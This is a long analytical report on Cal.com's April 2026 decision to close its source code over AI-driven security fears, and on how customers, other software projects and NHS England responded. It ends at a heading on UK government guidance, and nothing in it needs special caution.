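Suppose, using invented numbers, that being open source is worth $500,000 a year to a company in free marketing and outside help. The company loses $300,000 a year to people who copy the product or use paid features without paying, and spends $100,000 on the extra security work that public code requires. It gains $100,000 a year overall, so it stays open. Then AI makes attacks easier, and the extra security work rises to $300,000. Staying open would now lose the company $100,000 a year, so it closes the code.

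This company can truthfully say that it closed because of security, since nothing else changed. But if it had lost nothing to copying, it would still have been $200,000 better off staying open, even with higher security costs. Its critics can therefore truthfully say that business pressures were part of the decision. There is no good way to pick one as the real reason, because the company would have stayed open if either had been absent.

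Cal.com's own statements are fairly consistent with a mix of security and business motives. Pumfleet talked about protecting customer data and about where the company wanted to put its effort. The announcement was less candid, because it gave "one simple reason: security" and mentioned no commercial considerations. If there were any, the announcement was misleading on this point, even though the security concern was real.

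Cal.com's motive does not determine whether its security argument is correct. FOSS Force believed the company's explanation and still expected the plan to fail. Even if the founders had closed the code only to sell more subscriptions, an attacker without the source would face the same difficulties.

Motive matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Cal.com's statements that its production code now differs greatly from the public version and that it hopes to return to open source. A company that closed its code because of attackers might reopen it when the danger falls, but one that gained paying customers from the change would have a reason to keep it closed.

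### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be the dates on which Cal.com first discussed closing the code and began its private rewrites. If planning started soon after the flaws of January 2026, fear of attacks was probably the main cause, whereas a start a year earlier would suggest business reasons. Some commenters noted that Cal.com had launched coss.com, a site promoting open source, in 2025, which would be odd if it was secretly planning to leave open source. Others took the site as a sign that the company was already looking for a new direction.

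Cal.com could also publish how many serious unfixed flaws it had in April and how quickly it has fixed them since. Its account would be more credible if it kept up its scanning and testing after closing the code, but critics would have a much stronger case if it cut them.

Sales figures would test the commercial theories by showing whether free users had become less likely to pay before April, and whether more of them paid afterwards. Cal.com has promised this kind of openness before, when it described itself as an "Open Startup" that shared its salaries and core metrics. Prices are public, but they are a rougher guide. Sharma listed the standard plan at $12 per user per month in April, so a sharp price rise or a smaller free plan soon afterwards would suggest that Cal.com was using its new position to earn more.

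It would also help if Cal.com stated a condition for reopening the code. A Hacker News commenter asked the company to commit to returning to open source once the threat changed, and to say how it would measure that change. If Cal.com published such a test, outsiders could later check whether it kept its word. Cal.com could also reopen the code for some less sensitive features, such as the analytics dashboard. That would cost it some sales but probably add little risk, so a company worried mainly about attackers would have less reason to refuse than one protecting its revenue.

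## How did customers, self-hosters and contributors respond?

Some customers said they would cancel, while others had few complaints because Cal.com had left most of its core code public as Cal.diy. The change was probably hardest on small organisations that ran Cal.com's team features on their own servers. No large independent fork seems to have emerged, and the few available figures show no sign that paying customers left in large numbers.

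### What Cal.diy includes

Cal.diy is a fairly complete scheduling program for a single user. According to the software directory OpenAlternative's entry *Cal.com*, users can set up different types of event, take recurring bookings and accept payments through Stripe or PayPal. Cal.diy connects to Google, Outlook, Apple and other calendars, and to video services such as Zoom and Google Meet. It also has webhooks, which notify other programs when something happens, and version 2 of Cal.com's API.

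Cal.diy lacks team and organisation accounts, single sign-on, workflows (automatic reminders and follow-ups), routing forms (which direct a visitor to the right person) and the insights dashboard. Williams also lists some less obvious removals, such as the log of booking changes and all of version 1 of the API. Anyone whose scripts used version 1 has to rewrite them before moving to Cal.diy.

Williams says all free features remain, which may not be quite right. Sacra's *Cal.com* lists automatic reminders and follow-ups as features of the hosted service's free individual plan, but Cal.diy has no workflows.

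The Cal.diy README "strictly" recommends the program for personal, non-production use. The MIT licence still lets businesses use the code in production, but they can't expect Cal.com's help if something breaks. FOSS Force admitted that it had dismissed Cal.diy without trying it.

Cal.diy's maintainers are former Cal.com interns who worked on the product, and the company's engineers now focus on the commercial version. While Cal.com ran the public and private repositories in parallel, its engineers copied security fixes between them in both directions. Williams describes this in the past tense and doesn't promise that it will continue.

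This could become a problem because the two products probably still share a lot of code. If Cal.com fixes a flaw in the shared code only in its private copy, Cal.diy's users stay exposed. Publishing the fix may reveal the flaw to attackers, so Cal.com would want to repair its own service first.

### What it meant for a small company

*Cal.com Pricing Teardown*, written when the AGPL still applied, said companies could host the Free and Team plans themselves at no cost, and that these plans covered everything a young start-up needed. Cal.com now describes team features as part of the Enterprise Edition, so a company still running an old copy should check which licence covers its team code rather than assume it is the AGPL.

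On Lemmy, a small-business owner with the username neon_nova said the business needed round-robin booking, a team feature that lets clients book a service on a single calendar and assigns them any available contractor. neon_nova had been paying $15 per user per month for the hosted version and hoped to get the feature for free with Cal.diy. After finding that Cal.com had removed the feature, neon_nova started building a replacement with AI.

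For a company with five users that needs team booking, the choices look roughly like this:

| Option | Team booking | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the old version | Yes | No further fixes, and enterprise features still need a paid licence |
| Move to Cal.diy | No | Free, but the company has to maintain it |
| Use the hosted team plan | Yes | $75 a month, and Cal.com holds the data |
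| Pay to self-host | Yes | $450 a month if the price per user is the same |
| Switch to another product or build one | Depends on the product | Time to move or develop it |

Mann's *Cal.com* gives a price of $15 per user for the team plan and a minimum of 30 users for paid self-hosting. Customers have to negotiate the self-hosting price with the sales team, so the real price may be different, but the 30-user minimum makes it a poor deal for a company of five. Keeping the old version is easiest at first but gets riskier over time, because every fix published for Cal.diy may reveal a flaw in the old copies.

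Installing the software also became harder. A Hacker News commenter in the thread about Cal.diy quoted an email in which Cal.com said it would stop providing public Docker images, which package a program with what it needs to run. The recipient's team would have to build its own. In the same email, Cal.com asked the recipient not to use Cal.diy because it was not intended for enterprise use.

A July copy of the README still pointed to a Docker image for Cal.diy, but Pinggy, in a comparison of self-hosted scheduling tools, says there is no prebuilt image. Building one isn't especially difficult for an experienced administrator, but it adds work to every update. Pinggy still rated Cal.diy as having the most features of the booking-page programs it compared.

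### What contributors could and couldn't prevent

Outside developers who contributed code normally keep their copyright unless they sign it away. They can reuse their code in other projects and keep using every version of Cal.com published under the AGPL. Cal.com can't withdraw that licence from people who follow its terms. But the AGPL doesn't oblige a company to keep publishing new versions of code it has the right to relicense.

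How Cal.com got the right to close contributors' code depends on when they contributed. The project began under the MIT licence, so Cal.com needed no extra permission to close code from that period. It later moved to the AGPL. In *Changing to AGPLv3 and introducing the Enterprise Edition*, Pumfleet wrote of having seen big technology companies absorb MIT-licensed projects and wanting to protect the community's work. Cal.com needed contributors' permission to use outside contributions from the AGPL period in a closed product.

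Cal.com seems to have had permission to change the licence on contributors' work through contributor licence agreements, in which people who submit code give a project extra rights over it. In September 2022, Richelsen wrote in *Cal.com Longevity Guarantee* (2022) that if the company stopped supporting its repositories, it would release all of its AGPL and enterprise code under the MIT licence, in accordance with these agreements. So Cal.com already believed it could relicense contributors' code.

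The guarantee doesn't quote the agreements, so it is unclear what contributors signed. But permission to relicense their code under MIT would be enough, because anyone can use MIT-licensed code in a closed product. A contributor who never signed an agreement would have better grounds to object, at least if their contribution is still in the production code.

One commenter in the Cal.diy thread said a "bait and switch" isn't possible under the AGPL, especially if a project takes outside contributions. That is only true if the company hasn't collected the right to relicense those contributions. Another commenter advised projects to accept contributions without an agreement granting that right, so that no single owner can close the code later. But then the project can't easily change its licence for good reasons either.

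People who contribute to Cal.diy now automatically allow Cal.com to use their code in its paid version, because the project is under the MIT licence. One Hacker News commenter suspected that Cal.com had planned this, hoping to get free fixes. The licence gives everyone else the same right to use the code, including Cal.com's competitors.

### Who may fork the old code

Anyone may still fork the last AGPL version. A commenter in the Cal.diy thread pointed out that the repository's history contains the older code. A fork has to follow the AGPL, and it needs its own name because Cal.com owns the trademark.

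The AGPL doesn't cover the old enterprise folders, and moving them to a fork doesn't remove the need for a paid subscription. A team that wants to offer those features freely has to write them again.

Some people thought it would be easy to add Cal.com's paid features to Cal.diy. One commenter was tempted to try, noted that Cal.com had published a list of the features, and guessed that having AI write them would cost less than a $630 domain name. That estimate doesn't include testing the features and maintaining them for years, which would probably cost far more than writing them.

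### Complaints and defences

Commenters expressed a wide range of views in the Cal.diy thread and the larger Hacker News thread about the announcement. People who feel strongly are more likely to comment, so the threads can't show how Cal.com's users as a whole felt, but they do show what some people objected to.

The most common complaint in the Cal.diy thread was that Cal.com had used open source to attract users and contributors, then closed its code. A commenter who hosts Cal.com and runs a directory of open-source alternatives said projects are often abandoned but rarely do something like this. Another person asked whether abandoning the project would have been better. It probably wouldn't have been for someone who needs the software to keep working, because Cal.diy at least has maintainers.

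Other critics focused on the warning against production use. One quoted an earlier Cal.com blog article that recommended self-hosting to companies with sensitive information because it could add a layer of security. A defender replied that the two statements were compatible, because self-hosting can be safer if a company does it well, and Cal.com was only declining responsibility for those who do it badly.

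Someone else objected that the MIT licence already disclaims liability, and suspected the warning meant security fixes would get less attention. That may be true, since Cal.com had moved its own engineers to the private version. Williams also acknowledged that some automated tests involving Google and Stripe would stay off until the new maintainers supplied login details.

The reversal looks sharper than most critics realised in light of Pumfleet's older post about the AGPL. In it, he announced that Cal.com would publish its previously closed enterprise code and said this would improve security because researchers could review it. Critics made the same argument in 2026, when Pumfleet gave security as the reason for hiding the same kind of code. AI could have changed the security trade-off in the meantime.

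Most of the people who threatened to cancel had valued the freedom to leave. One customer planned to cancel the subscriptions of two companies and move them to Cal.diy or something similar. Another commenter warned that Cal.com also owns Cal.diy, but the customer did not mind and said they would pay for hosting only if they could leave without losing features. Someone at two security companies made much the same points in the larger thread and is probably the same person, so counting angry comments could exaggerate how many customers were leaving.

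Several people defended the company. One commenter in the larger thread wrote that Cal.com had raised money as a business, and doubted that it had ever promised to keep its code open forever. On this view, it was unreasonable to expect the company to keep paying for endless security scans so that others could have the product for free.

Cal.com had promised more than this defender assumed, even if a company doesn't generally owe strangers free work. In his guarantee, Richelsen called the core repository a "public good". He promised that if the company ever stopped supporting its repositories, ownership would pass to the top four contributors, and the company's leaders and early backers would fund a non-profit foundation for at least five years.

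Cal.com can argue that it never triggered the guarantee, because the public repository still has maintainers. In April it released the remaining core code under the MIT licence, as the guarantee described, but it made private the enterprise code that the guarantee would also have released. Users who relied on the 2022 post can fairly complain that Cal.com broke the spirit of the guarantee, even if it kept to the wording.

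Another defence was that very little had changed. One person called the move "a big nothing" because users could keep using Cal.diy under a freer licence. Others welcomed the end of the AGPL's sharing requirement, which some businesses avoid. This view is reasonable for someone with a personal booking page or a developer who wants to build a closed product on the code, but it doesn't apply to a company that needs team booking.

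Contributors' reactions are harder to judge because few commenters said they were contributors. One contributor remembered the project fondly, said working on it had taught them a lot, and wished the company luck.

### What people did afterwards

Some users switched to other software. A commenter in the Cal.diy thread had just installed calrs, a young open-source alternative, and was delighted with it apart from a problem with email encryption. Others noted that its developers had written much of it with AI, although one defended them as an experienced open-source company. There are several other self-hosted booking programs, but no reliable figures on how many people switched to them.

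Commenters in the Cal.diy thread also discussed why nobody had organised a fork like OpenTofu or Valkey, which developers created after HashiCorp and Redis changed their licences. One concluded that few people can have been using the open version. Another thought it would be cleaner to have an AI model extract a specification from the old code and write a new program from that. Two more called the code terrible, which would also put people off maintaining it.

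Cal.diy probably removed some of the demand for a fork, because it gave people a free version with existing maintainers. One commenter suspected that Cal.com had created it for this reason. Many companies also build their own systems on Redis and on Terraform, the HashiCorp program that OpenTofu copied, so they had more reason to share the cost of a fork than companies that use Cal.com for a booking page, which is easier to replace.

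Cal.diy has continued to attract attention on GitHub, where users can star projects as a kind of public bookmark. It had 41,161 stars on 15 April, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. It had 48,075 by early September, according to OpenAlternative's *Open Source Appointment Scheduling Tools using NodeJS*, and 50,443 by late November, about 23% more than in April. The average gain fell from about 49 stars a day before early September to about 27 afterwards. Publicity about the closure may explain some of the rise, and a star doesn't show that anyone has installed the program.

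Development seems to have slowed considerably:

- **Commits:** The official repository, *calcom/cal.diy*, contained 16,437 commits in May, or about 265 for each month since the project began. A copy from July had 16,478, only 41 more. The copy may not have been up to date, so the real increase could be larger.
- **Recent work:** In early September the latest commit was 15 hours old. In late November it was 15 days old, so work had not stopped but may have become less regular.
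- **Releases:** The latest version listed in late November was still 6.2.0, which was already out by 15 April according to NewReleases' *github calcom/cal.diy v6.2.0*. Cal.com had moved its commercial product to 6.4 when it closed the code.

The lack of a new numbered release matters most for security. Someone who waits for one before updating may have missed seven months of fixes, even if the maintainers have added them to the public code. Self-hosters have to follow the repository and decide when to build a new copy, which is hard for a small company without technical staff.

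### Paying customers and the chance of reopening

Cal.com has not published how many customers it lost. Sacra estimates that its annual recurring revenue rose from $6.2 million at the end of 2025 to $10 million in July 2026. If that is roughly right, the closure did not cause a collapse in sales. But Sacra's page gives two different figures for 2024 and puts the closure in April 2025, a year too early, so its estimates may be unreliable.

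Cal.com's revenue breakdown helps explain why angry users might have had little effect. About 60% comes from enterprise contracts, roughly 25% from companies that build Cal.com's scheduling into their own products, and about 15% from teams that sign up by themselves. If one in ten of those teams had cancelled, Cal.com would have lost about 1.5% of its revenue, assuming that they paid an average amount. These figures don't include self-hosters who paid nothing.

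The named customers include Retell AI, whose phone agents book appointments through Cal.com, and the payroll company Deel. Customers like these can't switch as easily as someone with a personal booking link, and many may have had contracts that ran past July. Any harm from weaker marketing to developers would also take longer to show up in sales.

Cal.com has not announced plans to reopen its production code. Puac promised hobbyists that Cal.diy would be free "forever". The MIT licence does protect the versions already published, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep maintaining them.

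## Did other software companies and projects follow Cal.com?

Richelsen and Ahmad both warned that other companies with open code faced the same choice as Cal.com. As of early December 2026, no software company appears to have closed its code and cited Cal.com's decision. Several publicly refused to close their code, and one small security firm said it was reconsidering an open-source release. A few other projects became more closed in 2026, or talked about it, but for reasons that had little to do with attackers.

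### What counts as following

Software projects close their code or change their licences every year, so a list of everyone who did so after April would make Cal.com look far more influential than it was. Four categories help to keep the cases apart:

- Followed and cited Cal.com: the organisation made public code private and gave Cal.com's decision as a reason.
- Closed for the same reason: it made public code private because AI helps attackers find flaws in it, but did not cite Cal.com.
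- Considered closing: it said publicly that it was weighing whether to close its code, or to hold back code it had planned to publish.
- Publicly refused: it responded to Cal.com's decision by saying that its own code would stay open.

A company closed its code for "the same reason" as Cal.com if it believed AI had made public code a danger to customer data, which is the reason Pumfleet gave in the announcement. Hiding code from competitors is a different reason, even if the competitors would use AI to copy it. Metabase's comment that Cal.com's decision was understandable doesn't count either, because it was an opinion about Cal.com rather than a decision about Metabase's own code.

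The main candidate for "closed for the same reason" is a public body, NHS England. No clear case has emerged among software companies.

### Companies that publicly refused

Discourse published the longest refusal to follow Cal.com, but Strix responded sooner. On 15 April, Strix, whose project had recently passed 24,000 stars on GitHub, said it was keeping its testing tool open source because transparency made it stronger. It also argued that people who defend software need tools as accessible as the ones attackers use. However, publishing a testing tool's code doesn't carry the same risk as publishing the code of a service that stores other people's appointments.

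Thunderbird Appointment is much closer to Cal.com because it is also a scheduling program. In the Hacker News discussion of the announcement, someone who identified themselves as the head of the Thunderbird project, best known for its email program, wrote that Appointment "will always be open source". They linked to its public repository and offered to help people replace Cal.com. One interested reader asked what the hosted version cost and suggested showing screenshots before the sign-in page.

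The comment included no security argument, so it doesn't show how Thunderbird judged the risk. The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because Cal.com made a longer and more formal one in its 2022 guarantee and still closed its production code less than four years later.

The third refusal came from a Cal.com customer. Someone at the security firms Distrust and Caution wrote in the same discussion that both would continue to open source "every line of code" they write, because they wanted customers to trust them. The two firms had chosen Cal.com over its many closed competitors only because it was open source and they could leave. They do security research and use only software they can inspect and change, so closed code would suit them particularly poorly. This was again a forum comment, and it did not discuss whether AI made the firms' own code easier to attack.

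An employee of Xata, a database company, wrote on Hacker News that it had recently done the opposite of Cal.com and made code open source, also citing changes caused by AI. Xata had considered the disadvantages, including that public code is easier to recreate and easier for AI agents to understand. The employee thought openness was better for security, because more people would examine the code sooner and flaws would not stay in it as long, but added that "time will tell".

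Xata's decision is useful evidence because it came before Cal.com's announcement. Xata considered the same change in AI and decided to publish more code. The other refusals were partly advertising. Thunderbird was recruiting Cal.com's users, Strix sells security testing, and Distrust and Caution present openness as a reason to trust them. None of these companies published figures on how often attackers had used its public code, so their statements describe how they saw the risk but don't help measure it.

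### What Secure Agentics considered

The clearest example of Cal.com's influence is Secure Agentics, a firm that had not yet published anything. About two weeks after the announcement, its founder, Corbridge, wrote in *Open Source Vs AI* that the firm had planned from the start to make its first product open source. Corbridge called this a philosophical and moral choice, and had relied on open-source tools because security practitioners sometimes have to read every line of a program before they run it on a client's systems. Cal.com's decision and the news about Mythos Preview led the firm to discuss the plan again.

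Corbridge listed three options:

1. Publish the whole product, knowing that anyone with a leading AI model and a free weekend could search it for flaws.
2. Search the code with the same AI tools before the release, and try to cover everything an attacker would.
3. Keep the core private, including the parts that handle customer data, and publish a smaller community version that people can inspect and contribute to.

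A company can easily combine the second option with the first by scanning its code and then publishing all of it, which is roughly what Discourse does with each release. The third is close to what Cal.com did, but Secure Agentics would separate open code from closed code according to where customer data is, while Cal.com mostly separated free features from paid ones.

Secrecy would also protect Secure Agentics better than it protects Cal.com, because attackers already have five years of Cal.com's code but wouldn't have a copy of a product that Secure Agentics had never published. But Secure Agentics' customers would lose more, because some of them may need to read the code before they are allowed to use the product. Corbridge was drawn to the security argument and stressed that Mythos Preview had found so many flaws partly because it could read entire codebases.

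In its newsletter, Corbridge said it was still undecided "in places" and asked readers whether their own answer would depend on the vendor's size and importance. What the firm chose afterwards is unconfirmed, so the newsletter is evidence only that it considered closing its source code, not that it followed Cal.com.

### Projects that feared copying

Some developers worried more about AI copying their work than about attacks. The best-known case, which came before Cal.com's move, is tldraw, a library for collaborative drawing. Willison (2026) reported in *tldraw issue* on 25 February that tldraw was moving its tests to a private repository. A thorough set of tests describes in detail what a program should do, so an AI agent can use it to write a new version and check the result. Willison thought tldraw was reacting to Cloudflare, which had used AI to rebuild much of the web framework Next.js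 in a week.

tldraw never moved its tests. According to Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, tldraw's Steve Ruiz later said the plan was mostly a joke. A hint at the time was that tldraw also filed a request to translate its source code into Traditional Chinese. So tldraw does not belong on a list of projects that closed because of AI, although the February report alone suggests that it does.

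Even if the plan had been serious, it would have been a poor defence against attackers, because tldraw would have hidden its tests and left its code public. Cal.com wanted to keep attackers from reading its code. A company worried about copying may have more reason to hide its tests than its code, because an AI agent can work out much of a program's behaviour by using it but needs a way to check that the copy is right.

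The fear of copying is reasonable. Bleasel describes a developer advocate at the database company Neon who rebuilt the company's web console with AI in about half a day, for around $100. In March, the maintainer of chardet, a library that detects how text is encoded, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and moved it to the more permissive MIT licence. The original author objected that this was not an independent rewrite. No court had ruled on the question by the end of October.

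But a copy can be much less secure than the original. In the first week after Cloudflare released its version of Next.js, the company behind the original reported seven vulnerabilities in the copy, and the security firm Hacktron found 24. One of them leaked login sessions between requests. Bleasel says this supports Discourse's position, arguing that people trust open source because of the people who read and maintain it, and that a copy doesn't come with those people.

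On 29 October, partly because of AI, Saidi (2026) announced a closed-source version of OnboardingKit, a library for the introductory screens of apps. In *Closing Up*, Saidi, who maintains more than 20 open-source projects, said it was the first of many projects to make this move and gave two reasons. One was that fewer people were reporting problems, sending changes or giving feedback. The other was that everything published on GitHub was becoming training data for models that would help others build the same thing without Saidi.

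Neither reason is about security, so OnboardingKit falls outside all four categories despite the date. The old version stays public under the MIT licence, so, as with Cal.com, AI companies can go on training models on it, and closing the project protects only the later work. Users of the old library are somewhat worse off than users of Cal.diy, because Saidi has archived the library and will not update it. The new version has a free tier and a cheap paid plan.

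### Projects that restricted contributions

Many more projects kept their code public but made it harder for outsiders to submit work. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how curl, a widely used data transfer program, ended its bug bounty. GitHub also began letting maintainers accept proposed changes only from people they had already added to a project. Both changes were responses to large numbers of low-quality submissions, many of them made with AI.

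These restrictions make it harder for well-meaning strangers to offer a fix, while anyone can still download the code and search it. Projects accept this drawback because they are short of time to review what people send. Bleasel mentions the restrictions together with Cal.com's decision, and they can look like a move towards closed source, but their effect on attackers is almost the opposite.

Chiang argues that the limits help with the volume of submissions but not with trust. A rule that keeps strangers out would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor or a later attack by a worm called Shai-Hulud, because in both cases the malicious versions came from accounts that the projects already trusted.

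### Companies that delay fixes

Some large companies acted on reasoning similar to Pumfleet's without closing any source code. In *Security and Vendor response*, an article for the industry group OpenUK, Saini describes new services that find flaws in open-source software, prepare fixes privately and give them first to paying customers or selected members. The companies argue that an attacker can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours.

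Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched one such service, Athena, on 15 June with members including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. Members send in flaws they have found, often with AI, and choose how long to keep them secret. Chainguard then supplies members with repaired versions before the flaws become public. Three weeks after the launch, Chainguard said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. IBM and Red Hat announced a similar subscription service, Lightwell, on 28 May. Lightwell adds fixes to the older versions that large companies still run, and Red Hat has promised to offer each fix to the original project as well.

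The original code stays open in these schemes, so the companies did not follow Cal.com. But for a while, only members have the fixes for flaws in the public code. Saini thinks the reasoning is "not obviously wrong", but objects that those who can pay get protection first for software that everyone uses. Judging the result would require knowing how long the public waits for each fix and how many fixes ever reach the original projects. Saini says none of the vendors publishes either figure.

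Pumfleet's idea arguably spread furthest here, though there is no evidence that these companies got it from Cal.com. Keeping a fix secret for a few weeks is also much easier to defend than keeping a whole program's source code secret, because it has a clear purpose and a natural end.

### How certain is it that few followed?

The best general evidence is a Linux Foundation survey of 225 founders and leaders in commercial open source, published in November. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) reports that AI had not changed most companies' open-source strategies. Those that did change theirs were nearly twice as likely to open more of their core product as to become more closed. Of the respondents, 72% called AI's overall effect positive and 8% called it negative.

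That makes a general retreat from open source very unlikely, but some companies could still have closed their code. If, hypothetically, 45 of the 225 had changed how open they were, a two-to-one ratio would mean about 30 had become more open and 15 more closed. The published summary doesn't report how many companies changed, or whether those that became more closed were worried about attackers, competitors or sales. The survey might also have missed companies that had left open source completely. The Linux Foundation also promotes open source, and Red Hat, one of the survey's sponsors, makes its money from it.

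The survey also helps explain why companies might hesitate. In it, 57% of respondents named brand recognition and trust as what set their company apart, more than named paid features or the size of their community. Closing the code puts some of that trust at risk, as Cal.com found with Distrust and Caution.

Many open-source projects also had little reason to follow, because they don't run a hosted service. Only 49% of the surveyed companies, or about 110, earn money from managed cloud services. The writer Drew Breunig argued on 14 April that security was coming to depend on whether defenders or attackers spend more on AI. Supporters of open source on Hacker News saw this as good news for popular libraries, since the many companies that depend on one can share the cost of checking it. Others replied that companies would not spend that money on the average library. A commenter pointed out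 that libraries usually come without any warranty, whereas a company like Cal.com may be liable for a breach.

General web searches don't turn up any companies that closed their code because of Cal.com, but such searches mostly find companies that announced what they did. A small company can make a repository private, or a start-up can decide never to publish its code, without telling anyone. Secure Agentics' doubts are known only because Corbridge wrote about them.

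Even if a random sample of 100 commercial open-source companies included none that had followed Cal.com, some uncertainty would remain. If 3% of all such companies had followed, a sample of that size would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the true share would probably be below 3%. But if outsiders could detect only one in four such closures, the same result would be compatible with a share of up to about 12%. A search that starts from news reports instead of a random sample can't support even that estimate.

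It would be better to take a list of companies that had public code on 14 April, see which repositories have since disappeared or stopped being updated, and ask the owners why. Eight months may also be too short to tell whether others will follow. HashiCorp restricted its licence more than two and a half years after Elastic, and Redis did so seven months after that. Companies may also reverse their decisions, as Bleasel notes that Elastic and Redis have since made their software open source again under the AGPL.

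No software company is known to have closed its code and cited Cal.com, and there was no visible wave of closures. The claim that hardly any company closed its code over AI attacks is plausible but unproven.

| Organisation | Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason | Link to Cal.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | April | Publicly refused | More people can find and fix flaws in public code | Direct reply |
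| Strix | 15 April | Publicly refused | Transparency makes its tool stronger | Direct reply |
| Thunderbird Appointment | April | Publicly refused | None given | Comment on the announcement |
| Distrust and Caution | April | Publicly refused | Customers' trust | Comment by a Cal.com customer |
| Xata | April | Publicly refused, having just opened code | Public code gets more scrutiny sooner | Decided separately, then commented |
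| Secure Agentics | About the end of April | Considered closing | AI can search public code for flaws | Cited Cal.com as a prompt |
| tldraw | February | Floated hiding its tests, but kept them public | AI copying | None, as it came first |
| OnboardingKit | 29 October | Closed, outside the four categories | AI training and little outside interest | Came later, for other reasons |
| curl | 2026 | Ended its bug bounty, code still public | Low-quality submissions | Different problem |

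## Why did NHS England close its code, and how did others in government respond?

The largest known closure on grounds like Cal.com's was by NHS England, the public body that runs the health service in England. On 29 April 2026, it told its software teams to make their public repositories private by 11 May because of what AI models could now do with public code. About two weeks later, the government's digital specialists recommended nearly the opposite. NHS England has continued to withdraw code since then.

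### The order of 29 April

The order was an internal guidance note called SDLC-8. Several people leaked the plan to Terence Eden, who used to be head of open technology at NHSX, a former digital unit of the health service. Eden published the note's main passages in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*.

Under SDLC-8, every repository is private unless a team can justify wider access. Staff elsewhere in the organisation may see the code if they have a legitimate need. The public may see it only if there is "an explicit and exceptional need" and NHS England's Engineering Board has formally approved it. Teams that wanted an exemption had to ask by 6 May, one week after the note went out, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026).

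A spokesperson told Digital Health News that NHS England was "temporarily restricting access to some" of its code while it assessed the effect of new AI models, and that it would still publish code where there was a clear need. This statement sounds milder than the note, which applied to all repositories. NHS England gave no date for ending the restriction.

Pumfleet worried that AI would find flaws in one program. In SDLC-8, NHS England also worried about what a model could learn by reading a lot of public material at once, including design decisions and configuration details. A server's name in one repository and a description of the network in another may be harmless separately but useful to an attacker who has both. This is a reasonable concern for an organisation with hundreds of repositories, although teams could also remove those details.

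### What prompted it

NHS England closed its code after researchers with access to the AI model Mythos told it about flaws in open-source software that the NHS uses, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2026) summary of an article in HSJ, a trade journal for health managers. The article, *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears*, reported that researchers had found Mythos could expose "pretty severe" flaws in commonly used software.

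One of them was Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, executive director of the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that studies threats to open-source technology. The lab had early access to Mythos. Harbuz said that attackers who exploited the flaws could seriously affect NHS services used by the public.

It is unclear whether the flaws were in code written by the NHS or in shared components. Patient Safety Learning refers both to open-source software used across the NHS and to open-source NHS software. If NHS programmers wrote the flawed code, making the repository private hides it from anyone who doesn't already have a copy. If the flaws are in shared components, the code stays public whatever NHS England does, and only a patch helps. Harbuz's comment that the flaws were "not unique to the NHS" suggests that at least some were in shared components.

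NHS England had shown signs of retreating from open source before Mythos or Cal.com's announcement. In December 2025 it took down its open-source policy pages without an announcement, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025). A spokesperson called this a routine clean-up of the website, but a source working with NHS England told Digital Health News that the reasons were security concerns and doubts about the organisation's capacity to maintain open-source software. If the source was right, the warning about Mythos sped up a change that some people in NHS England already wanted.

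No known document links the decision to Cal.com. Neither the published passages of SDLC-8, which give Mythos as an example of the danger, nor the spokesperson's statement mentions Cal.com. NHS England may well have known of Cal.com's announcement, which came 15 days before its note, but the researchers' warning is enough to explain the decision. On present evidence, NHS England closed its code for the same reason as Cal.com but was not following its example.

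### The objections of Eden and Harbuz

Eden argued that it was too late to hide the code. He had helped to back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow people to republish the copies. NHS England's *Open Source Healthcare Statistics* supports his argument. In June 2025 the three main NHS accounts on GitHub had 802 public repositories, and other users had made 1,139 forks, a figure that excludes private downloads.

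Eden also thought Mythos had probably "retained copies" of the repositories. An AI model doesn't store files the way an archive does, but an attacker can give it a downloaded copy, which has much the same effect. As with Cal.com, closing the repositories still protects code written afterwards.

Eden's better argument is that most of the repositories hold data sets, internal tools, guidance, research tools or page designs, and he saw nothing in them that could realistically lead to a security incident. Closing them would add no protection and would take the code away from people who reuse it. This is a strong objection to a blanket rule, but a weaker one to closing the remaining repositories, some of which may contain code for live patient services.

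Eden cited the NHS Covid contact-tracing app as evidence. His team at NHSX published its code as soon as the public could download the app. Millions of people installed it and hostile states had reason to study it, but Eden says the public code caused no security incidents. The example shows that the NHS can safely publish the code for a prominent service if the team prepares for it. However, the app, like most of Discourse's 13 years of public code, came before AI models could search code as well as they do now.

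Eden overstated how well AI tools work without the source code when claiming they are "just as effective". The agents in the Android tests did slightly better with the source code, and the government's specialists accept that access to it gives attackers some advantage.

Harbuz said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". His objection carries particular weight because he had reported some of the flaws himself and had no reason to play them down. However, he was not a neutral observer, because he leads an organisation that exists to protect open source. If the flaws were in shared components, his view is easy to understand, because NHS England had hidden only its own repositories and the flawed code was still public.

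The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone can use, study and change, objected in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that attackers can still examine the running systems. Strix had made much the same objection in April.

### The case for a pause

Some cyber security specialists thought NHS England was right to be careful. Saif Abed, a founding partner of the security consultancy The AbedGraham Group, told Digital Health News that the closure was "a sensible temporary step" while AI was changing the threat so quickly.

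The case for a pause is stronger than most critics acknowledged. NHS England had just heard about severe flaws and could not know how many more there were. An attack could interrupt treatment or expose medical records. Staff can make a repository private in minutes, but properly checking hundreds takes months. If even a few contained a serious mistake or a forgotten password, closing them briefly would keep the code from attackers who had not already copied it.

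But Abed then expected a published assessment of the threat that models like Mythos pose to the NHS, and a funded plan to reduce that threat. *Open by Default After AI*, an analysis for the Open Source Security Foundation, reports that NHS England had published no threat model by September (Kimmich and John, 2026). Without one, outsiders can't tell whether NHS England used the time to make its systems safer.

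A pause also achieves little if NHS England was only waiting for the danger to pass. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that on cyber security tasks the best models anyone can download matched leading closed models released only four or five months earlier. Kimmich and John see this as the strongest argument against closure, because attackers will soon have similar abilities without needing anyone's permission. It also gives NHS England more reason to worry about its unfixed flaws. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if staff use it to find and fix them.

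### The government guidance of 14 May

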